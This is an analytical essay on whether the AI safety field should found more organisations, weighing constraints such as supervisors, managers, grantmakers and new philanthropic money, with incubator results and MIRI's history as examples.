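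Kidd's version, *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), relies on growth rates at MATS. He reported that applications from would-be mentors were growing 50% a year and applications from scholars faster still, while the number of researchers who reached safety work grew only 25% a year. Over eight years, 50% annual growth compounds to a factor of 26 and 25% to a factor of 6. Kidd wants the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in that period, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. He concludes that hiring people one at a time will not be enough, and that the field needs founders and training programmes because each can bring in many people.

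His lower target is closer than it sounds, since 33 per cent a year is not far above 25 per cent. Applications are also a poor measure of supply. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026. The drop could mean that MATS is turning away good mentors, or just that more people apply because it is better known.

Kidd's multiplier also depends on Hobbhahn's third premise, that the staff of new organisations would otherwise contribute little. Suppose a researcher gives up research to found an organisation and hires eight people. If a share c of them would not otherwise have worked on safety, the field gains 8c − 1 researchers. With c at 75 per cent, the gain is five. At 12.5 per cent it is zero, and below that the field loses researchers.

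### Why existing employers do not hire them all

One reader of *There should be more AI safety orgs* used to think it was simply better to grow existing organisations, since they already have managers and office systems and their staff can work together. After asking people at several safety organisations why they did not hire more, the reader learned that large teams were harder to manage and slower to change direction than expected, and that one project's failure could damage the reputation of all the others.

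Habryka disagrees. He told Kidd that anyone who only wants a bigger field should join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research non-profit FAR AI, which can absorb a great many people, though he thinks the results would often be bad. Kidd doubts that a great founder would do more for the field's growth by joining one of these than by starting a new organisation. He also points out that the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year.

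The companies' growth shows that an employer with enough money can expand very quickly, so organisations are not inherently limited to growing by 20-odd per cent. Something else must be holding the safety non-profits back. If it is a shortage of people who can supervise research, new organisations will face it too. A commenter on *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead* made this objection, and expected a new technical organisation to compete with the existing ones.

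### What a failed organisation costs

Hobbhahn's third premise is that little is lost even if more than half of new organisations fail. Most of their staff would otherwise have done independent research on short grants or taken ordinary jobs, and some might have gone to work on making AI more capable. He thinks independent research suits few people, because almost nobody with a family or an established career will accept the risk. When an organisation closes, its staff can take their new skills elsewhere.

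This is plausible for staff, but the money could be spent on other things. Hobbhahn proposed a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000 to fund five people for six months. Twenty of these would cost $5 million to $10 million, and he estimated that the field's main funders were giving high double-digit millions of dollars a year in total at the time. A funder could reasonably decide that this was worth trying despite the cost.

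Ajeya Cotra, who then ran technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied to Hobbhahn. She wrote that seed funding for new organisations often brings complications that academic and career-transition grants do not, particularly when the founders are young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to do something else. Cotra gave no figures and said she was very uncertain and had had little time to think the question through, but she had seen such grants from the funder's side, which Hobbhahn had not.

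The two sides may also judge failure differently. Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, raised more than $20 million in roughly its first two years and later scaled down. Hobbhahn considers it mostly a success because, at worst, it trained many talented researchers. That may be right about Redwood, but almost any organisation would pass that test, so funders cannot use it to judge which ones were worth the money.

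Some organisations do harm, which is worse than failing. When Kidd praised founders, Habryka asked whether the central examples in AI safety weren't the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Kidd answered with a list that included Redwood, METR, Apollo, FAR AI and MIRI. The case for founding more organisations depends heavily on which list one uses. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large early grant, and a single outcome like that could outweigh dozens of small successes or failures, for better or worse.

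Hobbhahn answers that an organisation with less than about $50 million probably cannot train a model near the frontier, and that careful founders can limit what they publish. This addresses the fear of a second OpenAI better than the fear that a training programme's graduates will go to work on capabilities. At MATS, 80 per cent of alumni work in safety and, by Kidd's figure, 2 per cent work in capabilities, so the harm would cancel the good only if one capabilities worker did as much harm as 40 safety workers did good. This assumes that without MATS none of them would have done either kind of work. Someone like Habryka, who thinks that safety researchers at the leading companies have made the risks look smaller than they are, would count many of the 80 per cent as doing harm and might conclude that MATS does more harm than good.

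### Whether growth dilutes the field

An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement for AI safety because it would lower the quality of the field. Kidd says he does not really understand this worry. If outreach attracts weak candidates, funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high, forums can hide poor posts and, as a last resort, funders can slow the field's growth by making fewer grants. Most able people do not yet work on AI safety, so growth need not lower average quality. Even if it did, he would expect total impact to rise. In the model V = C × q, tenfold growth raises output as long as the average value of the work falls by less than 90 per cent.

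Habryka replies that many of the people a programme rejects still think they deserve a place, so they learn to look like the candidates who get one, and every signal that selectors rely on becomes less informative. In the worst case, organised groups try to make the field's judgement worse so that they can get in. He compares this with a market for lemons, in which sellers pass off bad used cars as good ones until buyers cannot trust any seller. He says elite universities face similar pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

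A made-up example shows how his objection differs from a simple fall in the average. A programme has 100 places, which it fills at random from the applicants who pass a test. The test passes 80 per cent of strong applicants and 5 per cent of weak ones.

- With 100 strong and 400 weak applicants, 80 strong and 20 weak ones pass, so 80 of the 100 places go to strong people.
- The field becomes popular and the number of weak applicants rises to 1,900. Now 80 strong and 95 weak ones pass, and strong people get about 46 places.
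- The weak applicants learn what the test rewards, and 15 per cent of them pass. Strong people get about 22 places.

The programme's acceptance rate falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent in the second step, so it looks more selective while its intake gets worse. Habryka was therefore unpersuaded when Kidd cited MATS's falling acceptance rate, because one would expect the same fall if more people were trying to game the process. Kidd had offered the rate only as part of the full picture. Habryka found the rising mentor ratings more interesting, but suspected that they rose because more mentors now want machine-learning skill and MATS sends them people who have it.

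Kidd also says that MATS has raised its bar in every programme for four years, and that he has felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. He may be right, but Habryka's mechanism works mainly through applicants who learn to pass the tests, and a selector might not feel that as pressure. The tests are also fairly weak. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that even the best assessments correlate only moderately with job performance, and that the busiest programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each.

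Kidd's safeguards would work best before growth. A funder who cuts grants after a few years of rapid expansion has to disappoint people who have built careers, friendships and influence in the field. This is a good argument for growing at a rate selectors can handle, but a weaker one against new organisations, since large employers attract imitators too. A candidate who has learned to please one employer may also fail to please another that uses a different test.

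### Exceptional people and experienced founders

Some people accept that growth would bring in many competent researchers and still see little point in it, because they think a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work. On this view the field can stay small as long as those few have jobs. Hobbhahn replies that:

- even if few people can contribute, there are probably more of them than the 100 to 500 the field employed;
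- nobody can reliably pick them out in advance, so it is better to spread the bets;
- the best people get more done with a team around them;
- value is also concentrated in a much larger field, so the pattern gives no reason to stop at the current size instead of at 10,000 people or a million.

The second reply is the most important, but it is in slight tension with his first premise. He trusts his own judgement that employers reject many people who could contribute, yet he also says that nobody can tell who will matter. These claims can both be true if competence is easier to recognise than brilliance. How much the field would gain from new organisations then depends on how good existing selectors are. If their choices were close to random, a field ten times larger would contain about ten times as many exceptional people. If they already pick most of the exceptional people, the newcomers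 will be mostly competent and occasionally brilliant, and the gain will be much smaller.

A related doubt is whether the founders would have enough experience, since Neel and others think an organisation needs at least one highly experienced founder. Hobbhahn would happily fund a fairly junior group for a year if it had a reasonable plan. He suggests that two to five people work together for six months to see whether they get on and can find an agenda, and disband without hard feelings if they don't. This is a sensible way to limit the losses when inexperienced founders fail, though it doesn't make experienced founders any more common.

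Kidd has had similar doubts. When he funded Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, in late 2023, he noted that there might not be enough high-level research talent to produce many viable organisations right away. He advised Catalyze to run a small trial before investing in a large programme.

### Start-ups and the pull of investors

Some entrepreneurs think that many of the new organisations should be companies. They argue that far more money is available for investment than for donations, and that a company can find out from its customers whether a narrow product works, while it is hard to find out whether an approach to alignment as a whole works. Organisations that support researchers could fund themselves from revenue, leaving donations for others, and successful founders could later fund other people. Most of the companies would fail, but these entrepreneurs expect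 the successes to make up for the failures. People who make this case tend to run or invest in such companies.

Pressure from investors remains a problem, since a safety tool for today's models can sell well even if it stops working on more capable ones. Investors also favour more risk than may suit a founder. A venture fund with twenty companies can do very well if one succeeds, so it wants each of them to gamble, but a founder who takes that gamble has only one company to lose.

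Advocates reply that they can build a community of investors who care about safety and think further ahead, and that charities also adapt to please their donors. They would also like safety start-ups to share a little equity with one another, so that each gains if another succeeds. Many could be public benefit corporations, whose directors have a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. These precautions are reasonable, but AI safety still has few patient investors. Hobbhahn, who is open to venture capital, advises founders to check that their strategy fits the investor's vision and to be honest about their goals, because otherwise they will end up in conflict with the investor.

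### What incubators have reported

If helping people to found organisations works, incubators should be able to show it. So far they have mostly published early results about themselves.

Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* describes a planned three-month programme in London for up to 20 researchers and entrepreneurs, at a cost of $635,000. Catalyze later raised about $130,000 for an adjusted version. It wanted at least 30 per cent of the new organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and hoped that three in five participants would find a co-founder with whom they were still working four months after the programme ended.

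The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Participants estimated that it had sped up their founding by about 11 months on average. At the end of the in-person phase, 85 per cent rated it at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time, though people who have just finished an intensive programme tend to rate it generously. If the 11-month estimate is accurate, Catalyze should count only 11 months of each organisation's work as its effect, because the rest would have happened anyway.

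Catalyze Impact listed eleven organisations from the pilot. They include TamperSec, which builds tamper-detecting hardware for AI chips; More Light, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies; and Netholabs, which records the brains of mice as a step towards emulating whole brains. The incubator has therefore produced organisations with different ideas. It had less success with co-founders, as at least seven of the eleven organisations named a single founder.

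Catalyze's later update picked out three promising organisations and the money they had raised through its network of donors:

| Organisation | Aim | Raised | Sought at the end of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | turn AI control research into a usable product | nearly $190,000 | $500,000 |
| Coordinal Research | automate safety research | $110,000 | did not yet exist |
| Wiser Human | model threats from AI agents and test safeguards | $15,000 | $400,000 |

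To meet Catalyze's target, four of the eleven would have to pass $1 million within a year. None of the three was close to $1 million, but the update came too soon to test the target, and Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* aims for grants of only around $50,000 to $300,000.

Coordinal also shows why survival rates need careful interpretation. Its founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, each appeared in the list of eleven with a separate organisation. A strict count might include both organisations as closures, even though their founders had stopped working alone and become partners, as the programme intended. Mehta says he cannot imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze.

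Seldon Labs runs an accelerator for companies in AI security and assurance. Its first batch, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, raised more than $10 million in total and signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic. Seldon Labs' *Seldon Lab Finale* announced six teams for the second batch, with a demonstration day in April 2026. The contracts are better evidence of demand than anything Catalyze has reported, since AI companies are paying for the products. They do not show how much the products reduce risk, and Seldon lists drifting away from safety-critical problems among its most likely failures.

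When a reader asked what difference Seldon had made, its co-founder Esben Kran took credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6 per cent of the $10 million. He also said that Workshop Labs had independently credited Seldon with the success of its funding round, and that Seldon had blocked a predatory investor and helped companies re-incorporate with a public-benefit mission. Some of this may matter more than the money, but the $10 million would be a poor measure of what the accelerator added.

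Adding up the incubators' successes would also count some companies twice. Kidd credits Halcyon Futures with helping to launch Lucid Computing, which is also in Seldon's first batch. TamperSec had been working full-time since September 2024, before Catalyze's pilot began, and thanks three backers besides Catalyze. Kidd lists organisations that Halcyon has helped but doesn't say how many closed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* names Halcyon and Constellation's incubator among the places where founders can get support, but gives no survival figures for either.

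### Whether founders are scarce

Kidd attributes the field's shortage of founders to temperament and to founders' low status. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, while founders have to persuade investors and launch things before they are ready. Researchers are also often paid more than founders. Hobbhahn noticed many people "lurking", who would not start an organisation themselves but would quickly join one if somebody else led it.

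*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* agrees about the incentives and adds another obstacle. Founders usually need credibility to get into an incubator or raise money, and the normal way to earn it is through research fellowships, which filter out most people whose strengths lie outside research. Yet the review found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. All the posts it found on the subject relied on anecdote or on reasoning from vague information, and it found no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising founders. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, guesses that more founders would help, but thinks it equally possible that there are already enough founders and too little support for them.

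The review's other figures are also guesses: low tens of organisations founded each year, fewer surviving, and perhaps only a few having much impact. McAleese's growth rates imply about 24 additional organisations a year, which fits the review's figure for foundings. MATS reports that 10 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni have founded an AI safety organisation, a high share for a programme that mainly trains researchers.

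The incubators' statements differ on how easy it is to find good founders. Catalyze received about 130 expressions of interest before its pilot and had thought it would probably find at least seven suitable entrepreneurs. Seldon's first worry about its second batch was that the best potential founders would take jobs at AI companies instead. Either incubator could help settle the question by publishing how many applicants met its standard and how many of those it turned away for lack of room. If many good founders were turned away, that would be a reason to fund more incubators, but if places stayed empty, another incubator would mostly compete for the same few people.

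## What limits growth: supervisors, managers, grantmakers and money

A new researcher needs somebody to supervise the work, an employer that can run a payroll, and a funder with time to read the application. When work needs several inputs, the scarcest one limits how much gets done. Economists call it the binding constraint. Suppose a field has 100 able juniors looking for work, money for 60 posts, and 15 supervisors who can each take three people. It can fill 45 posts, and more juniors or more money wouldn't change that, but one more supervisor would let it fill three more. With 20 supervisors, all 60 posts would be filled and money would become the constraint.

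Real inputs are less rigid than this, since a supervisor can take a fourth junior and give each of them less time. But the example shows why Hobbhahn's starting point, that many people are without posts, is weak evidence for founding organisations. A field that lacked only employers would have many such people, but so would a field that lacked supervisors.

People in AI safety disagree about which input is scarcest, and most of those who have published a view run a programme that would supply the input they name. They may understand that shortage best, but they have less reason to look for others.

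### Supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 people who hire for AI safety, lead research in it or fund it. They came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, safety start-ups, government bodies and funders. The main finding was that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise. Even an organisation with money can add only a few juniors per senior researcher before supervision gets worse, so it hires experienced researchers who can set an agenda and work with almost no supervision from the start.

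Because a bad hire takes up so much senior staff time, employers rely on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. They give much less weight to degrees, interviews and even publications. This is partly why fellowships matter so much, since mentors can watch fellows for months. Some employers still found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close guidance. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them screen four or five times as many people.

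Besides using a small sample, MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, spoke to few people in governance, and did not report how many interviewees held each view. It also interviewed only employers and funders, and an employer may find it easier to blame a rejection on a lack of supervisors than to say the candidate was not good enough. Still, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research by the training organisation BlueDot reached the same conclusion. Such a shortage would also explain why employers turn away people who have just completed training programmes.

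The finding also narrows the disagreement between those who want more organisations and those who want stronger research agendas. The people whom employers most want as supervisors are often the ones who could set a new agenda, so the shortage of supervisors is largely a shortage of people who can set agendas. Employers mostly ask for Iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas, but MATS Research suggests that training people who set agendas may be worth more to the field.

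A simple model shows how supervision limits growth. Let S be the number of supervisors, k the number of juniors each one takes, and p the share of juniors who become supervisors each year. Then

S next year = S × (1 + kp)

If k is 3 and p is 10 per cent, supervision grows by 30 per cent a year and doubles in just over two and a half years. These values are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured k or p. If a tenth of supervisors leave each year, growth falls to 20 per cent.

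Giving each supervisor more juniors may not speed up growth. Raising k, the number of juniors per supervisor, from 3 to 4 lifts annual growth from 30 to 40 per cent if p, the share of juniors who become supervisors each year, stays at 10 per cent. But if juniors develop more slowly because they get less attention, and p falls to 7.5 per cent, growth returns to 30 per cent and more people are badly supervised. To grow tenfold in four years, a field would have to grow by 78 per cent a year. With k at 3, that would require 26 per cent of its juniors to become supervisors every year.

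Recruiting senior people from outside makes a larger difference. A field that starts with 100 supervisors and grows by 30 per cent a year has 371 after five years. If it also recruits 20 outsiders each year, it has about 550, because the outsiders train supervisors too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists several organisations that give career advice to experienced professionals, but finds nothing for them on the scale of the university groups that recruit students.

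### What happens to 2,000 fellows

Fellows far outnumber new posts. The field, which McAleese puts at 1,100 people, would have to grow by about 180 per cent in a year to employ even 2,000 of the fellows expected to finish in 2026. In the model, with k at 3, that growth would require about 60 per cent of all juniors to become supervisors in the same year.

A summary covering several technical and governance programmes suggests, as MATS does, that about 80 per cent of alumni stay in the field, though its author warns that the figure may be unreliable. If 80 per cent of this year's fellows stayed, 1,600 to 2,000 people would enter AI safety in 2026, more than McAleese counted in the whole field. These figures are hard to reconcile, but some fellows may already have had safety jobs, and alumni of short or remote programmes probably stay less often than MATS alumni.

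The field may also be larger than McAleese's list. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that recruit and train people for AI safety, estimate that it has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred other staff, but they do not explain how they counted. If there were 3,000 researchers, growth of 25 per cent a year would create 750 new posts in the first year, or one for about every three fellows. Fellows would still outnumber new posts, but by much less than in McAleese's figures. A better count of posts would help more than another estimate of how many fellows there are.

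### Whether a new organisation adds supervisors

Founding an organisation does not by itself create anyone who can supervise. Suppose a researcher who supervises three juniors leaves to start an organisation, and fundraising and administration take up a third of the week, so the founder supervises only two. If nobody takes over at the old employer, the field loses one supervised post. If the old employer promotes a capable junior who takes on three people, the field gains two. But that gain comes from the promotion, which the employer might have made anyway.

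A new organisation adds supervision when its founder was not supervising people in AI safety before, or could not supervise enough of them. Examples are a professor who moves into the field and a researcher who is ready to lead but works under somebody with no intention of leaving. MATS Research also found that internal headcount limits stopped teams at some of the larger, well-established organisations from hiring, even though they clearly had room for more people. A senior researcher on such a team could supervise more juniors by leaving.

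Funders can therefore ask a founder how many people they supervised last year and who supervises those people now. Hobbhahn's preferred recruits, people outside the field or on short grants, would leave nobody without a supervisor, but they are also the least likely to have supervised anyone. An organisation of five such people may still learn to supervise itself, but the employers in the MATS interviews were looking for people who had already shown they could supervise.

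### Managers and operations staff

Research managers can do the parts of a supervisor's work that don't need a great researcher, such as planning projects, following their progress and helping juniors with non-scientific problems. This frees senior researchers to take on more people. In the model, research managers raise k without lowering p. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find, and suggests that some people who plan to do research would achieve more by managing it.

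Operations staff handle contracts, pay, recruitment and offices. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire more researchers, because nobody can run the hiring rounds or build the systems that a larger staff needs. Founders face this shortage sooner, since in a team of five the founder usually does this work and has to delay research. Founding new organisations and expanding existing ones therefore require the same people. The review describes a choice between juniors who care about AI safety and experienced managers who do not. Its account of senior operations staff is based partly on five unpublished interviews and other unpublished data.

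When a director leaves and no good replacement applies, a researcher may take over out of duty. The vacancy is then hard to see because the post is filled, but the organisation has a reluctant manager and the field has one fewer researcher.

Kairos and Constellation go further and call generalists the binding constraint. By generalists they mean programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff, founders and others who run projects without doing the research. They spoke to about 30 senior leaders and report that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer. They count more than 20 research fellowships but only about seven for everyone else, which train around 300 people a year. They also think each additional researcher adds less to the field than the last, especially outside the top tenth.

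They made this case while announcing a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists, and most of their figures come from experience and anecdotes. The size of the shortage depends partly on what counts as qualified, and they require strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected to a similar claim about people who build up a field, pointing out that the environmental and labour movements have employed organisers for decades and that the Sierra Club has chapters in every American state. The review's author had told an earlier reader that such people exist but are hard to find because their job titles rarely describe the work.

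The objection has force, because people can learn about AI safety in months but need years to develop the judgement to run a growing organisation. If employers were willing to teach AI safety, they might find many of the managers they need already working in other movements. Hiring from those movements would not help fill posts that depend on knowing who does good research, such as choosing fellows or advising donors.

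### Expanding an organisation or founding another

A new organisation needs a legal entity, a board, accounts, contracts for computing power and a reputation with funders. An existing organisation already has these, so its main difficulty in expanding is coordination.

Suppose a new five-person group needs the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff for administration and fundraising, while adding the same five people to an existing organisation takes up 3 per cent of each current employee's time. At an organisation of 20 people, the extra coordination takes the equivalent of 0.6 full-time staff, so expanding takes less staff time than founding a new group. At 50 people the two are equal, and at 100 founding takes less. These numbers are invented, but more than half of McAleese's technical entries have five people or fewer, so coordination is very unlikely to be what stops them from growing.

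Small organisations can also share recruiters, tests for applicants and office space, which lowers the fixed cost of founding one without requiring them all to follow the same director. Kairos and Constellation list a shared recruiting service among the projects they would like residents to build.

The better argument for founding new organisations is independence. A separate organisation can choose an agenda that no present employer wants and, unlike a safety team inside an AI company, can decide whose money to take. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR, for example, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. METR has also turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality.

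Organisations that share a funder gain less from being separate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. A second funder may therefore do more for an organisation's independence than a separate board.

### Grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where donations for AI safety go, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, he also says that grantmaking teams leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack the staff to examine them.

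Coefficient Giving's own growth supports Hazell's view. Its technical safety team gave about $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, while its staff tripled. Hazell thinks the 2025 grants did about as much good per dollar as the earlier ones. If the team had already been funding everything worthwhile, the extra grants should have been clearly worse. This is some of the best evidence for any constraint in the field, but the team may have hired because it planned to spend more, and the only measure of the grants' quality is the team's own judgement.

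Grantmakers are hard to recruit for the same reason as supervisors. A good one knows the field, has a wide network and can quickly spot the flaw in a proposal, but senior people with those abilities are usually needed elsewhere. Funders therefore hire juniors. Critics accuse them of judging work they have never done, particularly in policy. One grantmaker answered that advocates get so little feedback on what works that they learn less from experience than one would expect. That may be true, but a grantmaker who has never done advocacy gets even less feedback.

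The shortage of grantmakers may ease faster than the shortage of supervisors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. A new research supervisor needs years of research experience, but a new grantmaker may not. Hazell says his job at Coefficient Giving was his first real full-time job in AI safety. Hiring much faster could lower the quality of grant decisions, although the funders have not said so.

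The shortage of grantmakers favours expanding existing organisations over founding new ones. Evaluating a $200,000 grant to unknown founders may take as long as renewing a $5 million grant to an organisation the funder has known for years. A grantmaker with a large budget and little time will choose the renewal. More money would then expand existing organisations, even if everyone involved wanted new ones.

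Prizes offer one way around this, because a funder can pay for a result instead of judging every team beforehand. In the best-known case, 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. Success was easy to judge because anybody could see whether a craft had reached space twice in two weeks. A prize could work for a tool that meets a written specification, but it is much less suitable for a research agenda, whose worth may be disputed for years.

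### Money in late 2026

Coefficient Giving's public lists alone include about $400 million of grants for AI and related risks in 2025, at least four times what Hobbhahn estimated for all the main funders in 2023. The two totals differ in scope, but funding has clearly grown faster than staff, which would be surprising if money had been the main constraint.

Far more money may be coming. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the three channels for Anthropic's charitable plans and their conditions. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, holds a fourth large pool.

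| Source | Approximate value | What delays or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | the company owns the fund and has announced no timetable |
| Gifts pledged by Anthropic's staff, with the company's match | $70 billion | most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | the pledges are not binding, and sales may have to wait up to 365 days |
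| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | AI risk is part of one of its three priority programmes |

The first two values use the closing price on 23 November, the third uses the offer price of $83 a share, and the last dates from the end of 2025. All depend on what investors think an AI company is worth.

Little of the Anthropic money can move yet. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The Public Benefit Fund is a company, so it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, as a private foundation must. Staff can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts for future giving that have no minimum payout either.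 A gift can therefore take years to reach a charity.

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

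Much of this money goes to other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific data, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local non-profits that share $50 million. The programme closest to AI safety is AI Resilience, whose purpose the OpenAI Foundation describes as technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. That could include alignment research, but also a lot of work that most safety researchers would not consider part of their field.

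Nobody knows what share of Anthropic's money will go to AI safety. If 10 per cent of the value of the first two channels in the table went to the field over ten years, it would receive about $1.4 billion a year, more than three times what Coefficient Giving listed for 2025. At 1 per cent it would receive about $140 million a year. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators, who handled about $47 million each. At that rate, handling $1.4 billion a year would take about 30 more investigators. Most grantmakers handle far less, so the real number is probably higher. The field could hire that many within a few years, but the supervisors whom the money is meant to employ would take longer to supply.

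Founders have a recent reason not to count on pledges. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised grants to many non-profits and then collapsed with the exchange. Anthropic's shares are in a business with real revenue, and Transformer quotes one observer's view that gifts already made would be safe even if the AI industry crashed. But that would not help an organisation that had hired staff in the expectation of next year's gift.

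The new money could also influence agendas. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* quotes Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University and says they tend to "reorient their programs toward where the money is". Transformer expects evaluations, alignment research and moderate governance work to do well, and groups such as PauseAI and MIRI to receive little. More donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says he does not expect it to dominate. But donors who work at the same company and ask the same advisers would add less variety than the same number of independent donors. Evaluators that refuse the money will also have to compete for staff with organisations that accept it.

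### Whether the limit is political will

The constraints so far all limit how much safety work the field can do. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the field already knows enough to act, but that companies and governments do not apply that knowledge. On this view, serious regulation, even in one country, would probably remove most of the risk. The paper concludes that the next person or dollar should go to advocacy, because more research adds little while nobody enforces the results.

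The essay's author, who discloses running a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, blames a lack of contact with policymakers, and estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential ones have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In 2023 the AI industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. Only one of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentions "takeover".

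The figures are good evidence that the field has neglected advocacy, but weaker evidence that more advocacy would work. The estimate about policymakers is a guess, and a politician who has the conversation may still care more about jobs or competition with China. The count of submissions is also hard to interpret, because the author thinks many organisations censor themselves. A group that fears AI takeover may have left the word out to be taken seriously.

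The argument still leaves a need for research, because a law that requires companies to prove their models safe depends on somebody knowing what would count as proof. Advocacy should come first if existing practices would prevent most of the harm, but if they work only on today's models, a government that adopted them would soon need better ones. The author accepts that research finds dangers nobody had thought of and does not want research to stop.

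Advocacy faces constraints similar to those on research. The employers MATS interviewed wanted people who know how government works, which they thought people learn mainly by working in government. Posts are often tied to Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship or a security clearance. A successful group in London cannot cover another capital just by hiring more people at home. The only way to work there may be through a local partner or a new organisation, which makes the case for founding organisations stronger in advocacy than in most technical research.

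Money is also harder to get for this work. Coefficient Giving avoids whole categories of projects because of its position, and American law bars private foundations from funding political campaigns. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but says the shares in its Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. A new group that wants to restrict companies like Anthropic would have to look for individual donors, and many of the richest donors interested in AI safety are Anthropic employees.

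## Where research agendas have come from

A field with enough supervisors and money still needs worthwhile research directions. Whether more organisations can supply these depends partly on whether agendas usually develop before organisations are founded or within them.

The histories of well-known safety organisations include examples of both. A few programmes have also set out to produce new agendas, and the one that compared its results with its own target fell well short.

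### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI has the longest record. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, it started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the mission of building a friendly AI that could improve itself. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then decided that he had been wrong to expect greater intelligence to bring greater morality. MIRI's own account of what followed shows an organisation that kept its name and leading thinker while changing almost everything else:

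| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| from about 2003 | the alignment problem, then called "Friendly AI" |
| about 2006–2012 | building communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013–2016 | agent foundations, and helping the wider alignment field to start well |
| 2017–2020 | new alignment research with much more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | reassessment, with smaller research ambitions |
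| from 2023 | policy and communications, with some research |

So MIRI is an exception to the pattern that organisations seldom change direction once they have started.

The expansion that began in 2017 is the most useful part of this history because MIRI stated its expectations in advance. MIRI (2017) wanted to hire around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and estimated that its budget would rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It expected the amount of money it could use well to grow roughly in line with the number of researchers, and it did not expect to run out of top-priority work for them. People who want more capacity now believe something similar about the field as a whole.

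MIRI hired slowly at first, adding two research staff by late 2018. In 2019 it ran eight workshops for people interested in AI safety, and reported that its programmes had brought a good number of new hires to MIRI and other safety organisations. Its spending reached about $7.4 million in 2020, more than twice what it had once expected for 2019, although this included the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

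In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method developers use to train today's models through many small adjustments. Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. A year earlier, MIRI had described its progress as steady, though it was already disappointed with the concrete results.

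Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also thought the work was going too slowly to be ready before advanced AI arrived, so even a method that might have succeeded in thirty years could be the wrong one to continue.

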